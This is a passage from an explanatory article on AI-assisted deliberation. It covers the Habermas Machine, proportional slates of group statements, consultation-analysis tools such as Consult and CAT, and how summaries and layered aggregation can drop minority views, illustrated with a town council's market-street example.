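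Blair and Larson measured how well a statement fit a participant's opinion using *perplexity*, which is lower when the statement is easier to predict from that opinion. A perplexity of 3 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices between three equally likely words. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the worst-fitting participant's perplexity averaged 2.9 for Blair and Larson's best method, 9.7 for a version of the Habermas Machine that used the same small LLM, and 15.7 for the original machine's statements. Writing four drafts and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity for its worst-fitting participant gave 6.4.

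These figures show that the search works as designed, but they are weak evidence that the participant with the worst fit would feel better represented. The same LLM guided the search and measured the result, and no participants read the new statements. In a separate check on 42 people's views about abortion, Blair and Larson found that this kind of score correlated somewhat weakly with people's ratings of statements.

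With real opinions, the choice of rule may matter less than in the example. Google DeepMind researchers compared the highest-total rule with the worst-case rule in a 2022 predecessor of the machine. According to *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025), the researchers concluded that the results would be similar. This is plausible if most of the candidate statements were already compromises.

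None of the rules in the table account for what each resident has at stake. *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, an online letter to *Science* by Spang and Coeckelbergh, raises this objection. One of the two residents who rate M at 1 might lose a convenient shortcut, while the other might lose the only way to reach the clinic. The council should decide openly, before the machine runs, whether the second resident should count for more.

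### The method in 2026

The Habermolt platform, whose AI agents deliberate for their users, still picks its group statements with the Schulze method, but the agents write the candidate statements and there are no rounds. When an agent adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents rank it, and then recalculates the winner. Users don't critique the group statement directly, so Habermolt has dropped the step that gave minorities more weight in the 2024 study. Users can only change what their own agent has written, and few do.

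*Habermolt* also compares ten ways of writing a statement, and its results suggest that the voting rule matters much less than the source of the candidate statements. The Schulze winners beat a plain single-step LLM draft in 62% of one AI judge's clear verdicts and 93% of the other's. Applying a different voting method to the same rankings gave 57% and 88%. But when a single LLM wrote the candidates from a prompt that favoured distinctive minority positions, the winners beat the plain draft in only 14% and 23% of verdicts. The comparison covered just ten deliberations, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that designers can't help minorities just by asking for bolder drafts.

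With current LLMs, the Habermas Machine could process thousands of opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues warn in a follow-up that seeking everyone's endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing participants into small groups and combining the groups' statements in layers. They also point out that the method relies on people writing what they really think, which is less certain when a real decision depends on the result.

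Current models might also improve the predictions. In 2024, the machine's small ranking model predicted people's preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose LLM with no special training for the task. Both are now old, so a council building such a system today should repeat the comparison with current models to see whether special training is still necessary.

### Agreement as the goal

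Many of the machine's critics are political theorists, who mainly object that it treats agreement as the purpose of discussion. Palomo Hernández argues that the process cannot end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable, and that this misreads Habermas. On this reading, Habermas wants people to be open to agreement when they argue but does not expect them to reach it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but similarly questions what kind of agreement the machine produces and whether it includes people with different moral views.

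Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where the group stands. In their follow-up, they add that a statement could describe both what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees. They also describe the machine's output as a proposal for people to revise or reject, not as binding policy.

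This answers part of the objection. Both sides can accept an accurate description of their disagreement, and it would be useful to a council. But the study's endorsement question asked participants whether they personally agreed with the statement, not whether it described the group fairly. A system that learns from such answers gets little reward for reporting a conflict when it could write something vaguer that everyone likes.

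A designer could change what the system rewards. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that every draft should include a line naming the conflicts that remain, and that software should choose between drafts with a score such as

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how much it leaves out important critiques. Participants' representatives would help set limits on the four weights before the discussion starts, and people would have to approve the final text. Nobody has tested the full design. Its advantage is that it expresses the balance between agreement and minority positions as numbers that participants can debate.

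Palomo Hernández also criticises how the study chose its questions. An LLM wrote them from the researchers' examples, and the researchers then removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the machine doesn't depend on this method, since participants could choose the questions themselves.

### Participants who never meet

The machine's participants write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone. Palomo Hernández says that this rules out deliberation, because nobody can defend an argument or question someone else's. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, and the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

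Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants lose nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships. But people may write more honestly when nobody is watching, and confident speakers can't dominate. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues say that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, and leave open whether trust between participants is necessary for a good proposal, or for people to accept and carry it out later.

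The experiments can't settle this, because none of them compared the machine with an ordinary conversation. In the groups without a mediator, people only read and rated each other's opinions. A driver who uses the machine may learn from the group statement that some residents need a drop-off point, but can't ask one of them why the side street wouldn't do. The council could use the machine to prepare a draft and then invite residents to discuss it in person. The discussion would be particularly worthwhile for traders and cyclists, who will have to share the street whatever the council decides.

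### Trust in the machine's objectivity

Participants may also like the machine's statements because they think a computer has no opinions of its own. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to a summary by the research group MINT, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people's trust may depend on misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. Sætra's article in *Communications of the ACM* adds that people who believe a statement is neutral may examine it less critically.

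Some evidence supports this. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. The raters were right in that a human mediator may have a view about compulsory voting. But people chose the machine's objective, whose rankings it learned from and how it counted votes.

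In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues come closest to an answer when they propose explaining clearly how the machine works, showing participants the rankings it predicts for them and letting them correct mistakes. However, they present explanation mainly as a remedy for too little trust in algorithms, while Cohen and Kugelberg worry about people who trust this one for the wrong reasons. Telling residents only that every vote counts equally would probably increase their trust, even though the majority can still choose M. A council could test how much this matters by showing half of its groups the example with M, C and N before they begin, then checking whether those groups endorse the final statements less than the others do.

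## Choosing several statements that cover every sizeable group

A single group statement has to soften or omit whatever the group disagrees about. A slate of several statements can include those disagreements, because each statement has to represent only some of the participants. A town council using a slate would need a rule for deciding which residents get a statement. Otherwise, whoever compiles the slate could pick five statements that all suit the majority, or give a tiny faction as many statements as half the town.

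### Justified representation

The usual rule comes from research on electing committees. If n people share k places equally, each place belongs to n/k of them. With 100 residents and five statements, that is 20 people per statement. *Justified representation* requires that a group of this size, if its members agree on something, doesn't end up with nothing. A slate W fails if there is a group S and a statement a such that

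- |S| ≥ n/k,
- everyone in S approves of a, and
- nobody in S approves of any statement in W.

This guarantee is weak. If 20 residents all want the market street open to buses, the slate passes as long as one of them approves of a statement on it, even if the other 19 approve of none.

A slate cannot always include, for every member of every such group, a statement that member approves of. Suppose nine residents share three places, so that any three who agree on a statement deserve one place. Residents 1, 2 and 3 approve of statement A, residents 3, 4 and 5 of B, residents 5, 6 and 7 of C, and residents 7, 8 and 9 of D. Residents 1, 4, 6 and 8 each approve of only one statement, and each of a different one, so satisfying everyone would take four places.

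Justified representation can also leave much of the slate unconstrained. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that when organisers choose seven opinions, two very popular ones may satisfy the rule, and the other five could be anything. Stronger versions of the rule prevent this. In one that Grossi describes, a group that is large enough for m places and agrees on m ideas should get roughly m places.

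*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applied the rule to ranking comments about campus protests on the platform Remesh. This significantly improved representation without reducing other measures of conversation quality.

### The balanced version

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter version called *balanced justified representation*. Participants rate statements instead of only approving or disapproving of them. The possible statements include everything anyone could write, so a slate can fail the requirement because of a statement nobody has thought of yet.

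Each participant i is matched with one statement on the slate, written ω(i), and every statement gets the same number of people, n/k, rounded up or down. If uᵢ(a) is the rating that participant i would give statement a, the slate passes when there is a way of matching people for which no group S, statement a and rating t meet all three of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(a) ≥ t for everyone in S
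- uᵢ(ω(i)) < t for everyone in S

No group large enough to fill a place could name a statement that all its members would rate at t or higher while they all rate their own statements below t. If even one member rates their own statement at t or higher, the group's complaint fails.

Equal numbers make the slate reflect how common each view is. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people who hold one view and a tenth who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length, one for each side, satisfy the unbalanced rule but suggest an even split. The balanced rule gives the nine people 90% of the space.

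### Building the slate

Fish and colleagues' procedure uses an LLM to write a statement that suits many people in a given group and to predict how a particular person would rate a statement. For 100 residents and five statements, it works as follows.

1. The LLM writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining residents is as high as possible.
2. The LLM predicts how each remaining resident would rate this statement, and the software matches it with the 20 who would rate it highest.
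3. The software sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with everyone else until it has five statements.

To see why this works, suppose 20 residents would all rate some statement a at 6 or higher. Everyone eventually gets a statement, so one of the 20 must get theirs first, or tie for first. All 20 were still waiting when that round began, so the LLM could have written a, whose 20th-highest rating among the waiting residents was at least 6. The statement it did write had a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so everyone matched with it rates it at 6 or higher. That includes at least one of the 20, so the group has no complaint.

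### An example with 100 residents

Suppose 60 residents want the market street closed all week, 25 want it open, 10 want it closed on market days only, and 5 want it open only to buses. Each gives the top rating to a statement of their own view. There are five places for statements, one for every 20 residents. The 60 fill three places, and 20 of the 25 fill another. The last place is left for 20 people who hold three different views.

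The last statement has to suit all of them, because the 20th-highest of 20 ratings is the lowest. Here is an example of the choice, with invented ratings from 0 to 6.

| Possible last statement | Five who want it open | Ten who want market days only | Five who want buses only | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the street open" | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Close it on market days only" | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
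| "Open it to buses only" | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| "Don't close it completely all week" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The procedure picks the fourth statement. It is true of all 20 people left, but a councillor who reads it will not learn that anyone wants the street closed on market days. Half of the 20 do want this, but a group needs 20 people to claim a place of its own on the slate. The slate meets its guarantee in full and still covers a tenth of the town poorly.

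The five leftover residents who want the street open are better off, because another statement on the slate expresses their view. The majority's three statements may make nearly the same point. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* warns that balanced slates can include redundant opinions, which waste space on a short list. The majority's statements would be more useful if they gave different reasons for closing the street.

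### What the LLM has to get right

The proof assumes that the LLM always finds the best possible statement and correctly predicts who would rate it highest. Real models do neither perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model since overtaken by newer ones, on 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a seven-level scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. It was bad at identifying people who might agree with each other, so the researchers used clustering for that and had the LLM write a statement for each cluster.

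Boehmer and colleagues worked out how such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β levels, and the LLM's statements attract only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best possible statement would. The guarantee then covers a group only if it has 1/γ times the usual number of members and each of them would gain more than 2β levels. For example, if β is 1 and γ is 0.8, a group that would usually need 20 of 100 residents would need 25, and each member would have to rate the group's preferred statement more than two levels above what they have. They also prove that no other procedure could do much better with an equally unreliable LLM.

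The LLM must also be able to consider enough people at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if it can take in even slightly fewer than n/k people at a time, no procedure can guarantee representation. But their proof uses artificial cases in which every possible set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure, a random sample of participants is very likely to be enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population. A national consultation could therefore use the method without showing the LLM every response at once.

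For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend "trust, but verify". Participants vote on the slate and on statements that other participants wrote, and the organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a group with a valid complaint. Nobody has to trust the LLM's predictions, but this check can detect a missing view only if a participant has expressed it in a statement.

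### The abortion trial

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion and used the procedure to produce five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating.

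The same people rated a simpler slate, which GPT-4o wrote after a single prompt containing all the responses.

| | Full procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People whose statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People whose statement captured it less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a complaint, judged by the other slate's statements | 5 | 9 |

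A group needed 20 members for a valid complaint, so neither slate came close to failing this check. The figure of 84 mostly shows that five well-written statements can cover Americans' main positions on abortion, which any LLM's training data covers at length. The evidence for the procedure itself is its small lead over the single prompt. That lead might be larger on a local question where the model can't predict what people think.

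The raters had not written any of the responses the slate was based on, so the trial tested how well the slate matched the views of the wider public. It doesn't show whether the original 100 participants would have felt represented. The result was similar in an earlier version of the study, about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, where 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented.

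### How many statements to allow

The number of statements, k, determines how small a group can be and still have a claim to a place. Grossi notes that organisers might set k by how many ideas fit comfortably on a screen. However, the choice has a large effect on minority positions. The table shows how the places would be divided in the example with 100 residents.

| Residents | 5 statements | 10 statements | 20 statements |
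|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who want the street closed all week | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 25 who want it open | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 who want market days only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 who want buses only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared by people left over | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the council selects k statements, a group is guaranteed one that represents it only if it makes up at least 1/k of participants. If thirty of a thousand residents want the street closed on market days only, the council would need 34 statements to guarantee that their view is included, and few councillors would read that many. The council should choose k before it sees the responses, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can decide which groups are too small to be guaranteed a statement.

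Boehmer and colleagues suggest limiting the total number of words instead. If the council allows 200 words for 100 residents, each resident controls two words. The 60 get 120 words, the ten get 20, and even the five bus supporters get ten, which is enough for "Open the street to buses only, all week". Small groups get short statements instead of none, and each view's share of the words still shows how common it is.

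They built this into a system called PROSE and tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's comments from Bowling Green's consultation. They had GPT-4o estimate how each person would rate the slates from 1 to 6, rather than asking people directly. The prompt for these estimates was different from the one inside PROSE and more expensive. On the Bowling Green comments, PROSE averaged 3.54, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt and 2.76 for a version limited to five statements of any length. The five-statement slates were two to three times longer than the word limit but still left some people with a statement that hardly fitted them.

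These scores are weaker evidence than the abortion trial because no participant gave them. The two GPT-4o prompts often produced different ratings for the same person, so at least one of them must have been unreliable. Boehmer and colleagues also included slates that GPT-4o wrote from the topic alone. On reviews of an obesity drug, such a slate scored 3.15 and PROSE scored 3.39, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This suggests that a slate can look fairly representative without drawing on anyone's comments.

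Another option is to give up proportionality and cover as many people as possible, as Lindeboom and colleagues' method does. In the example, four statements would cover all 100 residents and leave one place unused. However, five bus supporters would get as much space as 60 people who want the street closed. The council could show the difference in support by printing the number of supporters beside each statement, which seems a small addition to make in order to include everyone.

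### Statements that conflict

The council can't both close the street all week and keep it open, but a proportional slate will contain both demands. It may also leave out a compromise. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and a slate with room for two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate two vaguer statements 2. Only the pair of specific statements satisfies the balanced rule. In the market street case, the same preference for specific views could exclude a drop-off point that nearly everyone would tolerate but few would put first.

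A slate therefore suits a council that has promised to reply to each main point. No decision could comply with every statement in a slate, so it can't be binding and fits badly with a promise to adopt the output or explain why not. *Habermolt* uses a single statement to provide "a shared position the group can act on". Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should at most inform decisions, and Revel and Pénigaud's warning against binding uses applies here too.

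Leaving the choice to councillors keeps it with people voters can remove, but it makes cherry-picking easy. If the slate shows that 60 people supported one demand and 20 supported another, the council can still side with the 20, perhaps because the closure would cut off their access to the clinic, but it will have to defend that choice. The council could also ask each group what would make the other's preferred outcome bearable and use the answers to draft a compromise.

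### Which questions reach the experts

In many deliberations, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator picks the few there is time to ask. This gives the moderator a good deal of power over what everyone learns. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) used justified representation to check these choices in 12 expert panels. Eight came from a 2023 deliberation on reforming American democracy, and four from international forums on AI that Meta held in 2023 and 2024.

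Nobody had asked participants to rate each other's questions. De and colleagues instead assumed that people value a question more the closer its embedding is to that of the question they proposed. A group has a complaint if some proposed question is closer to every member's own question than any chosen question is to any member's. The slate's score is

score = size of the largest group with a complaint / (n/k)

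and the slate passes if the score is below 1. On the first panel, 57 participants shared eight places, so a group needed just over seven members. The largest group with a complaint had six, which gives 6 / 7.125 = 0.84.

| How the questions were chosen | Panels with a score below 1 | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| By the moderators | 6 of 12 | 0.74 to 2.23 |
| At random (average of 100 slates) | 0 of 12 | 1.08 to 1.46 |
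| By an LLM that wrote new questions (average of 100 slates) | 9 of 12 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| By taking the best of those 100 LLM slates | 12 of 12 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
| By an optimisation program that picked from participants' questions | 12 of 12 | 0.24 to 0.53 |

The moderators failed on half the panels, but in three of those cases the group with a complaint exceeded the threshold by less than one person. The worst failure was on a 293-person panel about chatbots, where the threshold was about 27 people and the moderators' selection left a group of roughly 60 with a complaint. Picking questions at random would usually have done better.

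The optimisation program was bound to score well, because it searched for the selection with the lowest (best) score. More usefully, it did so with questions that participants had written themselves. Even the best of 100 LLM slates matched or beat its selection on only six of the 12 panels. People who hear their own words read out to the experts can see that they had some influence, which is harder to recognise in a question that an LLM has blended from several others.

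All the scores depend on whether similar wording means similar interests. De and colleagues tested the embeddings on pairs of Quora questions, and duplicates were rated more similar than non-duplicates about 87% of the time. But "Where will disabled people be dropped off?" and "Where will deliveries be dropped off?" are worded similarly, and an answer to one is little help to someone who asked the other. De and colleagues suggest asking participants directly during a live deliberation, which would show how often the embeddings are wrong.

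Their audit is now part of an online platform that organisers have used in more than 50 countries. It shows the moderator which participants proposed something close to each chosen question, so the moderator can mention this to them when putting the question to the experts. Other audits check individual comments rather than whole groups. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) checked ten statements that an older summarising method had picked from 75 Bowling Green comments, and found that several requests for better internet and cable television were underrepresented. A council could use a list like this to decide which comments to reread before it chooses a final set of statements.

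## Summarising thousands of comments without losing rare views

Most sponsors that collect free text want a summary. A summary has room for more views than a slate, but it doesn't guarantee that the views of small groups will be included. The software can miss them, or someone can remove them later to save space.

### From comments to a summary

Suppose 1,000 residents write to the town council about the market street. Software usually turns their comments into a summary in five steps.

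1. An LLM reads the comments and lists their topics, such as parking, trade and access for disabled people.
2. It assigns each comment to one or more topics.
3. The software counts the comments under each topic.
4. An LLM writes a summary of each topic.
5. The software links claims in the summary to the comments behind them.

Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's Jigsaw unit, covers much of this sequence. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* lists three main functions: identifying topics, sorting statements into them, and summarising the statements and any votes on them. Users can ask for broad topics only, or for subtopics and themes within those. This choice matters to small groups because a wish to close the street on market days could be listed as its own theme, but would probably be lost if users asked only for broad topics such as "road closures". Sensemaker produced the public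 report on the Bowling Green consultation, although Jigsaw still calls its methods experimental.

Consult, the British government's tool, gives officials a larger role. It searches all the responses for themes, whereas human analysts usually start from a sample. Officials edit the list of themes, and an LLM then assigns every response to the approved themes. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

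A mistake in the list of themes affects every later step. If no theme mentions market days, the software has to file the thirty residents' comments under the nearest theme or leave them unsorted. The count for "close the street" may then include people who oppose closing it all week.

### How well Consult sorts responses

The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, has tested it on live consultations. Reviewers read each response beside the themes Consult gave it and correct any they disagree with. The team then calculates an *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found):

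F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

If Consult assigns a comment only the theme "parking" and the reviewer adds "access", precision is 1, recall is ½ and F1 is about 0.67. The final score is the average F1 over all responses.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the Consult tool on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's report of the same name (2025) covers a much larger consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

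| | Cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Responses whose themes the reviewer left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| F1, Consult against a reviewer | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| F1, one reviewer against another | 0.81 (from an earlier test) | 0.71 |
| Themes that reviewers added | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes that reviewers removed | 763 | 6,498 |
| Median time to review a response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

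On these figures, Consult agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The comparison probably overstates Consult's agreement, though. Reviewers saw its answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to accept it. In the benefits test, the two F1 scores also come from different rounds, and experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. Scores can differ greatly between rounds. For a batch of responses from an organised campaign, Consult's F1 against reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42 in the first round and 0.86 in the second.

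Reviewers added themes two to three times as often as they removed them, so Consult more often misses something a person wrote than attributes to them a view they didn't express.

### Themes missing from the list

The F1 score mostly measures how well Consult applies its existing themes. For minority positions, missing themes matter more. In the Scottish test, both Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered. Consult used this label 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. Reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or to mark negative comments, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given". Without the reviewers, those responses would have been wrongly recorded as giving no reason.

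The reviewers later found that the LLM had included most of the missing themes in Consult's first, longer list, but these themes were lost when the list was shortened. A council can largely avoid this by keeping the long list and checking it again after the software has sorted the comments.

In the benefits consultation, officials chose themes from the long list, and reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses as "None of the above". This is a clear improvement, but it still leaves about 3,200 responses that made a real point no theme covered. Consult could not have flagged them because it did not have this label as an option. The Scottish reviewers understandably said they would rather not check every response in future, but then nobody would mark the unchecked responses "None of the above".

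The Incubator for AI takes the 4.5% as reassurance that Consult overlooked no common theme. That seems right, but Consult could still have missed uncommon ones, including minority positions. When the team checked whether Consult's errors changed the ranking of themes, it left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. The thirty market-day residents make up 3% of the town's comments, so this check would have excluded their view.

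Reviewers used "None of the above" for 4.41% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% from people who reported none. This is good evidence that, on average, the themes fit disabled people's responses as well as other people's. It can't show whether the themes covered opinions that are unusual among disabled people.

### Searching for rare themes

Britain's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a tool called CAT that lists rare views separately from the main themes. Only a few people may have mentioned these "golden insights", but they could matter to the policy. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that CAT found 75% of the themes that people had identified independently in the same responses. Half of CAT's own themes had no match in the human lists, and the test couldn't show whether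 these were errors or real themes that people had missed.

On live consultations, officials started from CAT's lists and corrected them. By this measure, CAT had found 90% of the final main themes and 90% of the final golden insights. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because officials who read only a sample of responses are unlikely to come across a rare view that the software missed. In one example, the department recommends reading 120 responses out of 5,000, on the assumption that every main theme appears in at least 5% of them. A random sample of that size has only a 0.2% chance of missing a view held by 5% of people, but a 30% chance of missing one held by 1%. If the paramedic's comment about the barrier is the only one of its kind among 5,000, the chance that nobody reads it is about 98%. Human analysts also sometimes read only a sample of very large consultations,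 whereas CAT processes every response. The software therefore probably gives the paramedic's comment a better chance of being noticed than an analyst reading a sample would, but the 90% figure doesn't measure how much better.

### DeliberationBank

The British tests measure whether software sorts comments the way officials would. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) instead studies whether people recognise their own opinion in the finished summary. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions asked people to take a side, such as whether tariffs would help or harm the country, and the rest were open-ended, such as how AI had changed their lives.

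Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion on one question and rated a summary of other people's answers from 1 to 5. They rated how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used these judgements to train a small language model as an automatic judge. It receives a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had 18 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise the original opinions, and used the judge to score their summaries. The models' overall averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, so a council using one of these models would have gained little by switching to another.

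To study minorities, the researchers collected about 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and AI. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as a self-described minority. They also looked for unusual opinions by turning each one into an embedding and measuring how isolated it was:

outlier score = average density around its nearest neighbours / density around the opinion itself

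A score well above 1 means that an opinion is more isolated than the opinions closest to it. On tariffs, the researchers took the highest-scoring tenth of opinions on each side of the debate. On AI, they first sorted the opinions into eight topics, then looked for outliers within each.

The table shows how much lower the judge scored each group than everyone else on how well the summaries reflected their opinion.

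| Group | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual opinions | about 0.03 | about 0.04 |

Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002. On the raters' five-point scale, a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point, and gaps of 0.03 to 0.04 are between a quarter and a third of a point. When the researchers repeated the test for unusual opinions on all ten questions, all 18 models had a gap, averaging 0.036.

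These differences are modest, but two very different situations could produce the same average. The summaries might reflect all unusual opinions slightly less well, or they might reflect most of them perfectly well and omit a few entirely, which would concern a council much more.

The scores also come from the trained judge, not from the people whose opinions the LLMs summarised. Its predictions correlate with human ratings at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general-purpose LLM in the same comparison reached only about 0.20, but a correlation of 0.48 still leaves a lot of error, some of which could affect the result about minorities. If the judge tends to give low scores to oddly worded opinions whatever the summary contains, unusual opinions will look less well covered than they are. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out, since randomly chosen opinions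 aren't especially odd. The correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two new questions, so the town council couldn't assume the judge would work for its own consultation.

The LLMs were asked only for "an overall summary of the comments". An instruction that mentioned minorities might have narrowed the gap. All 18 models are now old, but their gaps were similar, which gives some reason to doubt that a newer model alone would remove the problem.

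### The first hundred comments

The summaries scored higher as the LLMs received more opinions, but stopped improving beyond about 100 opinions. The researchers conclude that LLMs fail to make use of much larger sets of comments.

A simpler reason may be that a hundred comments usually include all the common views. Later comments mostly repeat those or add rare views, and including a rare view in the summary hardly affects the average score. If the summary of 1,000 comments includes the thirty market-day residents and the summary of 100 doesn't, only 3% of people are better represented. The average could stay flat even though reading the extra comments was worthwhile.

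A random sample of 100 comments has a 37% chance of missing a view held by 1% of residents, so a council shouldn't treat 100 comments as enough. It should also measure coverage for small groups separately, because an average can hide poor coverage of their views.

### Two kinds of minority

The self-described minority and the people with unusual opinions were mostly different people. The *Jaccard similarity* of the two groups, which is the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one, was 9% for tariffs and just under 10% for AI. The published figures for tariffs imply that each group had somewhat more than 100 members and that fewer than 20 people belonged to both. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 12 people by chance, so feeling outnumbered was only weakly related to writing something unusual.

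For example, one person who felt in the minority wrote that they weren't sure what tariffs would do and that more data was needed, but many others had written the same thing. Another person, who didn't feel in the minority, argued that tariffs were restarting conversations about race, though hardly anyone else made that argument.

The town council needs two checks for rare views, because each can miss comments that the other finds. Asking residents whether they feel outnumbered may identify the market-day resident, who may know that most neighbours want something else. It will probably miss the paramedic, who may assume that everyone knows about the route to the clinic. Software that looks for unusual text is more likely to find the paramedic's comment about the barrier, but it may pass over thirty sentences about market days because they use ordinary words.

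The two also need different things from a summary. A resident who feels outnumbered may want to see that the council knows some people disagree, which is partly a matter of felt representation. The summary has to include the paramedic's comment because an engineer can act on it only after reading it. But some unusual comments are much less useful than others. One outlier on AI came from somebody who used it to help ferment kombucha, and policymakers could safely have left that out.

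### Losing views in layers

Some exercises summarise discussions in layers, as Tessler and colleagues suggest doing with the Habermas Machine. People talk at small tables, each table summarises its discussion, and somebody combines the summaries in stages into a single report. This *hierarchical aggregation* makes a big discussion manageable, but a rare view reaches the final report only if summaries at every layer include it.

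Suppose the council seats 1,000 residents at random at 100 tables of ten, then puts the tables into ten groups of ten. A table reports a view only if at least two of its members hold it. A group passes the view on only if at least two of its tables reported it, and the final report includes it only if at least two groups passed it on. This seems a sensible way to keep a summary short, since it leaves out only views raised by a single person, table or group.

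If each of the ten units below has a chance p of holding or reporting a view, the chance that the view passes is

f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

The two terms after the 1 are the chances that none of the ten has the view and that exactly one does. For a view held by 8% of residents, f(0.08) is about 0.19, so about 19% of tables report it. Putting 0.19 back into the formula gives the chance that a group of tables reports the view, and putting that result in gives the chance that it reaches the final report.

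| Share of residents who hold the view | Chance that a table reports it | Chance that a group of tables passes it on | Chance that the final report includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19% | 59% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 9% | 21% | 66% |
| 3% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Among 1,000 opinions, a view held by 80 people almost always reaches the top, while one held by 30 people does so about 7% of the time. Counting the opinions directly would find all 30.

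Whether a view reaches the final summary also depends on where the people who hold it sit. Eight people are enough if they sit in pairs at two tables in each of two groups. But if the thirty market-day residents fill three tables in the same group, their view is dropped at the last step because only one group passes it on. A council that seats people by neighbourhood could therefore leave out a problem that affects only one neighbourhood, however strongly everyone there feels about it.

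The percentages are only an illustration, because human note-takers and LLMs don't follow a fixed rule of two in ten, and either might keep a striking point that only one person made. Each table can easily reduce the risk by passing up a tally of every view, including those with one supporter. The tallies then add up to thirty wherever people sit.

Software can also try several arrangements, which would be a lot to ask of people at real tables. With a 7% chance each time, ten random seatings would give the thirty residents a 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52% chance of appearing in at least one report. CAT does something similar when it looks for themes. It runs several LLM analyses of the same responses, shuffling the responses into different batches each time, and then merges the themes it finds. The merging can still lose a rare view.

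### Counts and separate sections

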